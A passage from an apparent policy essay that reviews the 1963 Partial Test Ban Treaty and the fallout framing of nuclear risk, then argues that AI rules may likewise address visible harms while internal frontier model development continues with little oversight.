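The treaty also somewhat reduced the danger of war. It was the first agreement to limit nuclear weapons, and Kennedy called it an "opening wedge" in the effort to stop their spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and the first limits on missiles in 1972. Wittner, in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, credits these agreements with helping to curb the arms race and prevent nuclear war. The superpowers might have signed the later treaties anyway, since they had their own reasons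 to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The 1963 treaty also ended superpower tests of the largest bombs. In 1961 the Soviet Union had exploded a 50-megaton bomb, and no country has tested anything close to that size underground.

Overall, framing nuclear weapons as a fallout problem conveyed a small part of the concern about nuclear war and displaced some of the public pressure behind it. But without protests over fallout, open-air testing would probably have continued after 1963, which would have been worse for people's health and would have done no more to slow the arms race.

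### What underground testing suggests about AI rules

AI companies could do what the weapons laboratories did, removing the harm that people notice and continuing the dangerous work out of sight. A developer can stop its chatbot from flirting with teenagers and still train a more capable model for use inside the company. Few measures cover such a model, though SB 53 does and the FRONTIER Act would.

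The AI safety movement may also have less to lose from a partial win than SANE did. Nuclear war was the public's leading worry before the treaty, so SANE had a lot of public concern to lose. Extinction from AI comes last in most of the message tests, and few voters would stop campaigning about it because a legislature had passed an age-check law. The greater danger is that the small number of legislators and donors who already care will decide the problem is under control, as the student radicals did in 1963.
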